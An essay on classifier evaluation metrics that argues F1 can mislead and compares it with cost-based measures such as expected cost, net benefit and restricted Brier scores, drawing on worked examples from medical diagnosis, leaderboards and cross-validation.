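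A bigger problem is that the remaining properties don't single out one measure. Gösgens and colleagues describe a family of measures that have all of them. Each member divides TP × TN − FP × FN by an average of two products: positives times negatives, and flagged times unflagged cases. A parameter r sets the kind of average, and MCC is the limit as r goes to 0. The properties don't determine r, but the ranking can depend on it. With r = 1, the measure ranks the cautious classifier first and the middle one last, as MCC does. With r = 100, it ranks the middle classifier first and the eager one last.

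### A compromise that depends on the competitors

Another option is to look for the fairest ranking of classifiers instead of the right value for each one. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, define the distance between two rankings as the share of pairs of classifiers they order differently. The best compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall is then the ranking halfway between them.

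For precision and recall, this compromise is always the ranking of some F-beta score. Each pair of classifiers that precision and recall rank in opposite orders would tie at some value of β², and the median of these values is the β² that gives the compromise. F1 is the right choice only if β = 1 produces the same ranking, which never happened in the simulations that Piérard and colleagues ran with 20% positives.

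In a 2025 paper, Piérard and colleagues applied the method to about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background in video. Across 53 videos, the best β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs of programs the same way. For the remaining pairs, F1 matched the best compromise about 78% of the time. They also show that F1's ranking approaches precision's as positives become very rare, so recall can end up having no effect on it.

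Adjusting β may not give a compromise between ranking by precision and ranking by recall. The three classifiers with equal F1 scores all tie at β = 1. Any lower β ranks them exactly as precision does, and any higher β ranks them exactly as recall does.

The halfway ranking treats precision and recall as equally important, regardless of how the errors affect people. It also depends on which classifiers are compared, because adding one can shift the median and reverse the order of two others. Competition organisers often have to announce their score before they see any results, so they can't calculate β from the entries. Piérard and colleagues suggest choosing a score based on an assumed distribution of results instead, but they find that different distributions lead to different scores.

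### Leaderboards and automatic tuning

The practical defence of F1 is that competitions need a winner. The managers behind the Message Understanding Conferences wanted one number for ranking systems, and competition organisers still do. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe two risks of using several measures instead. One classifier may win on some measures and lose on others, so the classifiers can't be fully ranked. The results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

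A ranking can go in circles when there are at least three measures and the classifier ahead on most of them wins. This can't happen when the only measures are precision and recall and a classifier must be at least as good on both and better on one to rank higher. That rule can still leave some pairs unranked. In the video comparison, an average of 38% of pairs had one program ahead on precision and the other ahead on recall, so the better program depends on what the user needs. F1 ranks these pairs using a trade-off between precision and recall that the user didn't choose.

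A leaderboard can sort by F1 and also show precision and recall, so that readers can re-sort by what matters to them. Adding more measures to the formula wouldn't help because, as Hand and colleagues note, a weighted sum of several measures is still a single measure.

Automatic tuning is a harder case, because a person can't judge each of the thousands of settings a program tries. Christen and colleagues call F1 dangerous for this purpose. A tuner that maximises F1 would rate the cautious, middle and eager classifiers equally, so one more correct decision on the test set would be enough to determine whether it chose the classifier with 12 false alarms or the one with 148. The choice of score also affects which classifiers get built. On two simulated sets of 100 points, Hand and colleagues found that optimising MCC, the error rate or F1 produced straight boundaries between the classes at very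 different angles.

Tuning does need one number, but that number can be one of the two rates, with a limit on the other. Hand and colleagues suggest this for situations where the class sizes are unknown, for example fixing specificity at 0.9 and comparing recall. The same idea separates the three tied classifiers:

| Limit | Then maximise | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at most 0.05 | Recall | Cautious |
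| Precision at least 0.70 | Recall | Middle |
| Recall at least 0.90 | Precision | Eager |

A limit is crude because, under the second rule, a precision of 0.699 disqualifies a classifier and any precision above 0.70 earns nothing extra. But a hospital or a moderation team can say what recall it requires, or how many false alarms it can handle, more easily than it can choose β. The need for a single number therefore justifies giving a tuner a clear objective, but not leaving the other results out of the report.

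### Publishing the four counts

If a paper reports precision and recall beside F1, along with the number of positives and negatives, a reader can usually reconstruct the whole confusion matrix. For the cautious classifier, a recall of 0.650 on 300 positives means 195 true positives. A precision of 0.942 then means 195 × (1/0.942 − 1), or 12 false positives. Subtracting from the class totals gives 105 false negatives and 688 true negatives. Without the class totals, a reader can't recover the true negatives, and so can't calculate specificity, MCC or informedness.

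Even with the totals, the reconstruction can fail. If a classifier has no true positives, its precision is 0 whether it raised one false alarm or a thousand. A more common problem is rounding when precision is low. A precision printed as 0.02 could mean anything from 39 to 66 false alarms for each true positive, a difference that would matter to the people checking them.

Authors can avoid both problems by publishing the four counts, which take up no more space than four scores. Readers can then calculate any measure they want, estimate its uncertainty, and, if their cases are similar, estimate the precision at their own prevalence. But the counts describe only one threshold. Christen and colleagues recommend showing a precision-recall curve when users will set their own threshold, and authors could add the counts at a few thresholds along it.

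## The case for scoring by the cost of errors

Once a paper publishes the four counts, readers can weight each miss and each false alarm by the harm it does and add up the total. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the best classifier is the one whose errors do the least total harm. The harm doesn't have to be measured in money, and only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. This cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed positive.

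This is the bill for the three classifiers that tied on F1, and for two rules that ignore the data:

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 105 | 12 | 1,062 | 225 |
| Middle | 50 | 100 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Eager | 20 | 148 | 348 | 1,500 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 700 | 700 | 7,000 |
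| Flag nothing | 300 | 0 | 3,000 | 300 |

All three classifiers have an F1 of 0.769, but the eager one has the lowest total cost at a cost ratio of 10 and the highest at 0.1. Some of them also do worse than using no classifier. At a cost ratio of 10, flagging everything has a lower total cost than using the cautious classifier, and at 0.1, flagging nothing has a lower total cost than using the middle or the eager one.

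If a miss costs 1.6 and a false alarm costs 1, all three classifiers cost 180. Their equal F1 scores therefore mean equal costs only at this ratio. Someone choosing among the three needs to know whether a miss costs more than 1.6 false alarms, but not the exact ratio.

Like F1, the bill stays the same if a test gains thousands of easy negatives, because correct rejections cost nothing.

### The price that F1 implies

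Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated, so that about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive. Flagging a case with score s costs, on average, (1 − s) times the price of a false alarm. Leaving it unflagged costs s times the price of a miss. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

s ≥ 1/(1 + cost ratio).

The threshold is 0.09 at a cost ratio of 10 and 0.91 at 0.1. It depends on the costs and on nothing else.

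The threshold that maximises F1 follows a different rule. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated scores, it is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of positives plus the number of flagged cases. Flagging one more case with score s adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2s to the numerator, so F1 rises if s is more than half the current F1. Flagging cases in descending order of score therefore raises F1 until the scores drop to half of F1.

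Setting the two thresholds equal gives the cost ratio that someone accepts, knowingly or not, by maximising F1:

cost ratio = 2/F1 − 1.

| Best attainable F1 | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.769 | 0.385 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

Tuning for F1 makes the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms depend on the quality of the model. Suppose a hospital replaces a weak model, whose best F1 is 0.4, with a strong one, whose best F1 is 0.9, and tunes both for F1. The threshold moves from 0.20 to 0.45. A patient to whom both models assign a 30% risk of cancer gets a follow-up under the old model but not under the new one, although a missed cancer is as harmful as before.

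The other cases in the test set also affect how F1 weighs one kind of error against the other. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a score of 0.1 should be flagged if it has the highest score in its batch. In a large batch where every other case scores 0.5, the best F1 is about two thirds, so the threshold is one third and the same case should not be flagged.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it can't exceed 0.5, and the implied ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is never below 1. This makes F1 the wrong target for anyone who minds false alarms more than misses, such as the owner of a spam filter that deletes the messages it flags.

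An uninformative model gives every case the same score, which is the prevalence, p, if the scores are calibrated. Flagging everything then gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, or p/(1 + p) here, which is below p, so every case is flagged. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything is always the best policy for F1 with such a model. If 1% of cases are positive, this policy produces 99 false alarms for each positive found. Flagging nothing would have a lower total cost whenever a missed positive costs less than 99 times as much as a false alarm.

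Van Rijsbergen's assumption of diminishing returns could justify giving misses and false alarms a relative weight that changes with the model's performance when one person is reading one list of search results. A changing weight makes much less sense for a series of patients, because the harm of missing one person's cancer doesn't depend on how well the model did on the others.

### Expected cost

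Expected cost is the average bill per case:

expected cost = (price of a miss × FN + price of a false alarm × FP)/number of cases.

It can also be written with the rates:

price of a miss × p × (1 − recall) + price of a false alarm × (1 − p) × FPR.

In the second form, an analyst can replace the test set's prevalence with the one expected in use, as a clinic does when it calculates its own precision.

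An expected cost of 0.6 is hard to judge on its own. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* therefore divides it by the expected cost of flagging everything or of flagging nothing, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means users would be better off ignoring the classifier. The cautious, middle and eager classifiers score 1.52, 0.86 and 0.50 at a cost ratio of 10, and 0.75, 3.5 and 5 at a cost ratio of 0.1.

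The definition also allows more decisions than classes. A doctor looking at a brain scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. F1 can't score the third option, but under this definition each option has one cost if there is a tumour and another if there isn't.

The same paper rewrites F1 in terms of costs:

1 − F1 = (FN + FP)/(number of positives + number of flags).

The numerator gives both kinds of error the same weight. The eager classifier makes 168 errors and the cautious one 117, so by that measure the cautious one should score better. But the eager one flags 428 cases and the cautious one 207, so the denominators are 728 and 507, and both fractions come to 0.231. When two classifiers make the same number of errors, F1 favours the one that flags more cases, whether or not the flags are right. The paper calls this an odd thing to reward, and recommends giving misses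 more weight if they matter more.

Expected cost is already the standard measure in speaker verification and language recognition. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks and advises against both F-beta and MCC. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost is more general and easier to interpret than the alternatives. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, also aim to minimise total cost, and define a weighted accuracy for that purpose.

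### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the cost ratio as a threshold probability, t, the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which is a cost ratio of 9. Net benefit uses this to convert false positives into true positives:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

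where N is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. A net benefit of 0.15 is as good as finding 15 cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies, and doing no biopsies at all has a net benefit of 0.

Net benefit equals the prevalence minus an expected cost in which a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs t/(1 − t). Prevalence is constant on a given test set, so net benefit and expected cost rank classifiers with fixed decisions identically.

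Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compare net benefit with F1 on four imaginary cancer tests. A fifth of the patients have cancer, and doctors would do at most 10 biopsies to find one. The biopsy counts are for 10,000 patients:

| Test | Recall | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers found | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
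| Specific | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| Sensitive | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 5,900 | 1,900 | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive | 0.99 | 0.47 | 6,220 | 1,980 | 0.48 | 0.151 |
| Biopsy everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.111 |

Moving from the sensitive test to the highly sensitive one takes 900 more biopsies to find 100 more cancers, or nine each, which is within the doctors' limit. The next step costs only four biopsies per extra cancer. Net benefit therefore rises down the four tests, while F1 is highest for the specific test, which misses 40% of the cancers. At these prices, that test is worth exactly as much as doing a biopsy on everyone. (Assel and Vickers call the F1 ranking the complete opposite of the right one, but the extremely sensitive test is very slightly ahead of the highly sensitive one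 before rounding.)

Raising β does not reliably correct the ranking. F2 still puts the sensitive test above the highly sensitive one. F3 gets the order right at a prevalence of 20%, but at 12.5% it wrongly favours the extremely sensitive test over the sensitive one. At that prevalence, the extremely sensitive test leads to 11 extra biopsies per extra cancer found, above the doctors' limit of 10. F3 would accept up to 14, because the number it accepts changes with the score, as F1's does. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can rationally fix β in advance. An analyst who knew the prevalence and the performance of every test could find a β that gave the right order, but only after calculating the harm from each test's errors, which would make β unnecessary.

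F1 also fails when the best policy is to do nothing. Suppose a cancer affects 0.1% of patients, a test for it has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and doctors would do at most 20 biopsies to find one case. Among 100,000 patients, the test would lead to 10,070 biopsies and find 80 cancers, or about 126 biopsies per cancer found. (The counts that Assel and Vickers print for this example don't match their rates, so these are recalculated.) That is far above the doctors' limit, so the test's net benefit is negative and ignoring it is better. The test's F1 is 0.016, while the F1 of doing no biopsies is 0 or undefined, depending on the convention, so F1 either favors the test or can't compare the two.

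### When people disagree about the costs

The main practical objection to scoring by cost is that people often disagree about the cost ratio or have only a vague idea of it. The objection has some merit, but using F1 doesn't avoid the problem, because F1 also implies a cost ratio, which nobody chose. A rough estimate is often enough. Anyone who thinks a miss is at least twice as bad as a false alarm should prefer the eager classifier to the other two, whatever the exact ratio.

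A decision curve extends this to a range of opinions about the right threshold. It plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for each model and one each for treating everyone and treating no one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows one for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries for a reasonable threshold, the answers ranged from 5%, equivalent to accepting 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour, to 40%, equivalent to accepting 1.5.

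The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians could agree to use the model without agreeing on the threshold. The margin was modest at some thresholds. At 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving everyone advanced surgery. Using the model would spare 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but miss 20 cancers, a trade-off worth about 13 additional correctly treated cancers. The model's F1 score here is 0.82, which doesn't show how small its advantage is over advanced surgery for everyone.

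ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women: 23% more of them had malignant tumours than it predicted. Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the doctors' preferences, 10%, so it penalises a model whose probabilities are inaccurate. Analysts usually calculate expected cost at whichever cut-off makes it lowest, which was 6% for ADNEX. Net benefit is the better guide if doctors will use the probabilities as they are, and expected cost is better if someone will adjust the cut-off first.

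The lines for two models can cross within the range that people consider reasonable. People who disagree about how bad each kind of error is then have reason to prefer different models, and no measure can settle that disagreement. Sometimes they don't have to agree, because when a model reports a probability, a worried young patient can choose a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who dreads the procedure.

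When every model flags the same number of cases, all the measures favor the same model, so the costs of errors don't affect the choice. This happens, for example, when a hospital has 20 intensive-care beds and will fill all of them. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) therefore ask first whether the decisions are independent or share a fixed quota, and then how precisely anyone knows the threshold.

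### Averaging over possible costs

Developers often have to choose a model before they know who will use it and at what threshold. They can average each model's expected cost over many possible cost ratios, as one well-known measure does.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower scores are better. A predicted probability of 0.3 gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the case is negative and 0.49 if it is positive. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the lowest expected score.

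Flores and colleagues use an older result to connect this to costs. Imagine many users, whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user with threshold t pays t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, and flags every case with a score of at least t. Consider a message with a score of 0.3:

- If it is harmless, the users with thresholds up to 0.3 flag it by mistake. Adding up what they pay and averaging over all users gives 0.3²/2, or 0.045.
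- If it is harmful, the users with thresholds above 0.3 miss it, and the average cost is 0.7²/2, or 0.245.

Both are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the expected cost averaged over all thresholds. (The theorem in the main text of the paper leaves out the factor of two, but the proof in the appendix has it.)

Other common measures are also averages of expected cost, up to rescaling. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, had already translated many of them into expected loss. They differ in how much weight each threshold gets:

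| Measure | Thresholds that count |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only 0.5, where both errors cost the same |
| Net benefit | One threshold, chosen by the user |
| Brier score | All thresholds equally |
| Log loss | All thresholds, with extra weight near 0 and 1 |
| ROC AUC, for a calibrated model | Thresholds in proportion to how often the model gives that score |
| H-measure | All thresholds, with weights fixed in advance |

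Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Many developers train models with it but don't report it.

The H-measure came out of Hand's 2009 criticism of ROC AUC. The weights in ROC AUC come from the model's own scores, so it in effect judges two models by different error costs, as F1 does. Hand proposed fixing the weights in advance and suggested a distribution concentrated near equal costs. Flores and colleagues object that experts find it hard to say how spread out such a distribution should be. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* extends the distributional approach by deriving training objectives from several ways of describing uncertain costs.

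Any average of this kind can mislead once the threshold is known. Hand and colleagues warn that its ranking may not match the ranking at the threshold people end up using. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives an example in which a fifth of patients have a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, which is deadly if missed and fairly easy to treat. One test has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, and another has a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95. Doctors would want the first. Its net benefit at a threshold of 5% is 0.169, against 0.098 for the second, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.41 against 0.14. Converting each test result into the probability of disease given that result changes the Brier scores to 0.139 and 0.117, which still favour the second test.

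The Brier score gets this wrong because it averages over users who would treat only at a risk of 50% or 90%, and no doctor would wait for a risk that high here. Flores and colleagues reply that the average should cover only plausible thresholds. To restrict it to the range from 5% to 20%, they raise every score below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every score above 0.20 to 0.20. They calculate the Brier score of these adjusted predictions, subtract what perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by the width of the range. The sensitive test then scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.18. Lower is better, so the sensitive test ranks first, as the doctors want.

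The rest of their reanalysis is less convincing. In their table, a model labelled as well calibrated has a worse ordinary Brier score than a version of it that underestimates risk. That can't happen with a strictly proper score and a million simulated cases, so something probably went wrong with the labels or the simulation. The argument for restricting the range doesn't depend on those rows.

Their second example uses real data on breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about when to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of them tuned for a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. Between 1.66% and 3%, its restricted score was about 18% better than theirs. A model built for that range should be expected to do better there, but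 anyone choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it.

### What papers report and what the medical guidance advises

Few researchers report any of this. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, which covers machine learning in general, FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and CHIL, which covers health. Among papers with binary classifiers, these shares reported each measure:

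| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| ROC AUC | – | – | 78.8% |
| PR AUC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

ROC AUC was the second most common measure at ICML and FAccT, after accuracy, though the paper gives no exact figures for it. Every other measure, including F1, appeared in fewer than a quarter of the papers at each conference. So the usual practice outside health research is to score classifiers as if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad.

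The survey is weaker evidence on how often papers use the measures that Flores and colleagues recommend. They report that proper scores such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. But the language model was told to use a fixed list of names in its summary, and the list included neither the Brier score nor net benefit. People checked only a handful of papers by hand, and found that the figures for accuracy and the two areas were reliable but those for precision and recall sometimes depended on judgement.

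Medical statisticians have gone furthest in rejecting F1. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that predict a medical outcome. They checked whether each measure is proper, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether it either describes statistical performance alone or weighs the costs of errors correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither. It fails the second because it leaves out true negatives, a judgement about what matters that isn't based on actual costs. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

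The ADNEX model gives an example of F1 failing the first test. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities to match the outcomes better, the Brier score improved but F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The correction raised the predicted risks, so more women were above the threshold. Recall increased, but not enough to offset the effect of lower precision on F1. Someone who selected models by F1 would have kept the less accurate probabilities.

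The guidance seems to be wrong in making one exception for F1, which it lists as proper, in a weak sense, when the threshold equals the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues showed that the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1, which equals the prevalence only by coincidence. For example, if the prevalence is 0.01 and the best F1 is 0.4, the best threshold is 0.20. Correcting this would make the guidance slightly more critical of F1.

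Van Calster and colleagues recommend replacing F1 with ROC AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in each class. They also reject requirements such as a recall of at least 0.90, because the same limit can imply very different cost ratios. One model might reach that recall by adding two false alarms for each extra positive it finds, and another by adding fifty. This criticism is fair when the limit replaces a discussion of costs, but not when it reflects how many flags people can check.

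The guidance covers models that estimate probabilities for medical decisions. It doesn't cover tasks such as finding lesions in scans, where true negatives are not well defined. Adding up the costs of misses and false alarms still works for those tasks, because it doesn't require counting true negatives.

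## Averaged F1 scores and scores from few positives

Many published F1 scores are averages over several classes or several test sets. Researchers calculate these averages in different ways, and the choice of method can change the score by more than the gap between two competing classifiers. Other scores are computed from so few positives that chance could account for most of the differences between them. Both problems matter whether or not one accepts F1 as a good measure.

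### Micro, macro and weighted averages

When a system sorts cases into three or more classes, each class has its own F1 score, which treats that class as positive and all the others as negative. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, give an example with 100 cases:

| Class | Cases | Cases given this label | Correct | F1 |
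|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 74 | 77 | 70 | 0.927 |
| 3 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 0.833 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the three classes' F1 scores, 0.689. Weighted F1 is their average weighted by each class's share of the cases, 0.866. Micro F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes.

If every case has exactly one true label and gets exactly one predicted label, micro F1 is the same as accuracy. Each mistake is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. The 13 mistakes here count as 13 false positives and 13 false negatives, so micro F1 is 174/(174 + 13 + 13), or 0.87. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a paper on forecasting clinical assessments, leaves out micro F1 for this reason. Micro F1 doesn't help anyone who chose F1 because accuracy gives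 little weight to rare classes.

Macro F1 responds to rare classes. Suppose the system also assigns class 2 to the two class 1 cases that it got right. Accuracy falls only from 0.87 to 0.85, but macro F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58. A large drop seems right, since the system is now useless for class 1. But only two cases out of 100 changed, so macro F1 can also swing a lot by chance. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) uses micro F1 as its main measure because macro scores can be unstable when some classes are very rare. Micro F1 is steadier because it gives those classes very little weight, so it is a poor choice if they are the ones that matter.

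Weighted F1 is harder to justify. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and shows that an additional error can raise it. Suppose a system labels all 10 cases of class A correctly, but mislabels all 10 cases of class B as C and all 10 cases of class C as B. Weighted F1 is 0.333. If the test set gains an eleventh case of class A and the system labels it B, weighted F1 rises to 0.338, because the class that the system handles well now has more weight. This problem doesn't affect comparisons on a single test set, where the weights are fixed and correcting a mistake always raises the score.

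### Two formulas with the same name

Some researchers calculate macro F1 differently, by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example from Takahashi and colleagues, this gives 0.691, almost the same as the 0.689 from the other formula, but the two formulas can give very different scores.

Suppose a test has 100 cases of class A and 20 of class B. A classifier labels 20 of the A cases correctly and calls everything else B. For class A, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2. For class B, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. Each class has an F1 of 0.33, so the mean F1 is also 0.33. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.60, so the second formula gives 0.60. Averaging precision and recall first hides that neither class scores well on both.

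An even-handed classifier that gets 60% of each class right comes out ahead on one formula and behind on the other:

| Classifier | Accuracy (micro F1) | Mean of the class F1s | F1 of mean precision and mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Even-handed | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Opitz cites a 2019 proof by Opitz and Burst that the gap between the formulas can reach 0.5. The lopsided classifier comes close to that gap if class A has a million cases and the classifier still labels only 20 of them correctly. The mean of the class F1s is then almost 0, and the second formula gives 0.50.

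Fang and colleagues, who entered a 2023 language-processing competition, wrote that they had trained and validated their models without knowing that the organisers used the second formula. That formula fails more often on small tests. According to Takahashi and colleagues, it is undefined whenever a class is missing from the test or the classifier never predicts that class.

### The reasons papers give

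To find out how researchers justify their measures, Opitz read 42 papers in which the organisers of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, described their classification tasks. Macro F1 was the most common measure. Only 10 of the papers printed a formula. Thirty-one gave no argument for their choice or used a stock phrase such as "As is standard", six gave a weak argument, and five gave a sensible one. (The paper puts this last group at 10.9%, but the other percentages leave 5 of 42, or 11.9%.)

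A typical weak argument for choosing an average is that the classes are imbalanced. Imbalance doesn't determine how the score should weight the classes, and researchers use it to support opposite choices. *RespCCT and FreqCCT* (2026), which classifies respiratory diseases from sound recordings, uses macro F1 because 83% of its audio frames come from one disease, which it says makes equal weight for every class necessary. The paper on seizure letters cites imbalance as its reason for preferring micro F1.

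Macro F1 gives each class's score the same weight, so people often argue that it treats all classes equally, but class sizes still affect those scores through precision. The even-handed classifier, which recognises 60% of each class, has a macro F1 of 0.52 with 100 cases of class A and 20 of class B. With 100 of each, its macro F1 would be 0.60. Macro recall, the average of the class recalls, is 0.60 both times. It is therefore a better choice for a score that ignores class sizes, and for two classes it is the same as balanced accuracy.

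A better argument would start from how people will use the system. If the test data has the same mix of classes as real use and all mistakes are equally bad, accuracy estimates how often users will get a right answer. Opitz suggests leaning towards macro measures when that mix is uncertain, and reporting accuracy and macro recall together.

### Averaging over test folds

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train a classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. They then have ten F1 scores to combine. Christen and colleagues doubt that averaging F1 scores makes sense at all.

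Suppose each of the ten folds contains one positive, and the classifiers find five of the ten and raise no false alarms. F1 is 1 in the five folds with a hit. In the other five, the classifier flags nothing, so precision is 0/0. Counting these folds as 0 gives a mean F1 of 0.5, while skipping them as undefined gives 1.0, even though the classifiers missed half the positives. Adding up the counts from all ten folds gives 5 true positives and 5 misses, for an F1 of 0.67.

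Real data produce similar gaps. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, trained a standard classifier on two tasks with news stories from Reuters, using four folds. About 1% of the stories were positive, which left three or four positives in each fold:

| Way of combining the folds | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the folds' F1 scores | 0.69 | 0.67 |
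| F1 of mean precision and mean recall | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Mean F1, skipping undefined folds | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| F1 of mean precision and mean recall, skipping undefined folds | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| F1 from pooled counts | 0.58 | 0.77 |

In the first task, 18 of the 19 false alarms fell in two folds. Averaging F1 across folds lets those 18 lower only two of the scores, but pooling the folds counts every false alarm in full. In the second task, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, and skipping that fold left its four misses out of the score.

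Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they had set, to see which method came closest to it. Pooling the counts across folds was almost unbiased. When positives were rare, counting an undefined F1 as 0 made the scores too low, and skipping folds with an undefined F1 made them too high. Pooled scores also varied least from run to run when at least 5% of cases were positive. Forman and Scholz recommend pooling for all F1 scores from cross-validation.

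The mean of the folds' F1 scores is too low partly because missing one more positive lowers F1 by more than finding one more raises it. In a fold with four positives and no false alarms, finding three gives an F1 of 0.86. Finding all four raises it by 0.14, while finding only two lowers it by 0.19, so good and bad luck don't cancel out in the mean. Counting undefined scores as 0 also penalises cautious classifiers, which sometimes flag nothing, and so favours those that raise more false alarms.

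Unlike F1, ROC AUC should be averaged across folds, Forman and Scholz recommend, unless the classifiers are supposed to be calibrated. Each fold has its own classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean something different from 0.6 from another. In one of their examples, the four folds had an average ROC AUC of 0.92, but sorting all the scores into a single list gave 0.80.

Pooling is right for folds, which are arbitrary slices of one dataset, but it can be wrong for units that matter individually, such as patients. Suppose one patient's scan shows a 4,000-pixel tumour, and a program marks 4,000 pixels, 3,600 of them inside the tumour. In another patient's scan, it misses a 40-pixel tumour entirely. Pooling the pixels gives an F1 of 0.90, because the small tumour adds only 40 missed pixels. The scans' separate F1 scores are 0.90 and 0, and their mean of 0.45 is a fairer summary because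 the program missed the tumour in one of the two patients.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Even a correctly pooled F1 is an estimate that would differ in another sample of cases. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, estimate this uncertainty using the Jaccard index, which, unlike F1, is a simple proportion, so standard methods for proportions apply. They calculate a 95% interval for the index with the Wilson method, which works well in small samples, and convert both ends to F1.

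Here is what their method gives for classifiers with a precision and recall of 0.80:

| Positives | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With 30 positives, an F1 of 0.80 could come from a mediocre classifier or a very good one. With ten times as many positives, the confidence interval is about a third as wide.

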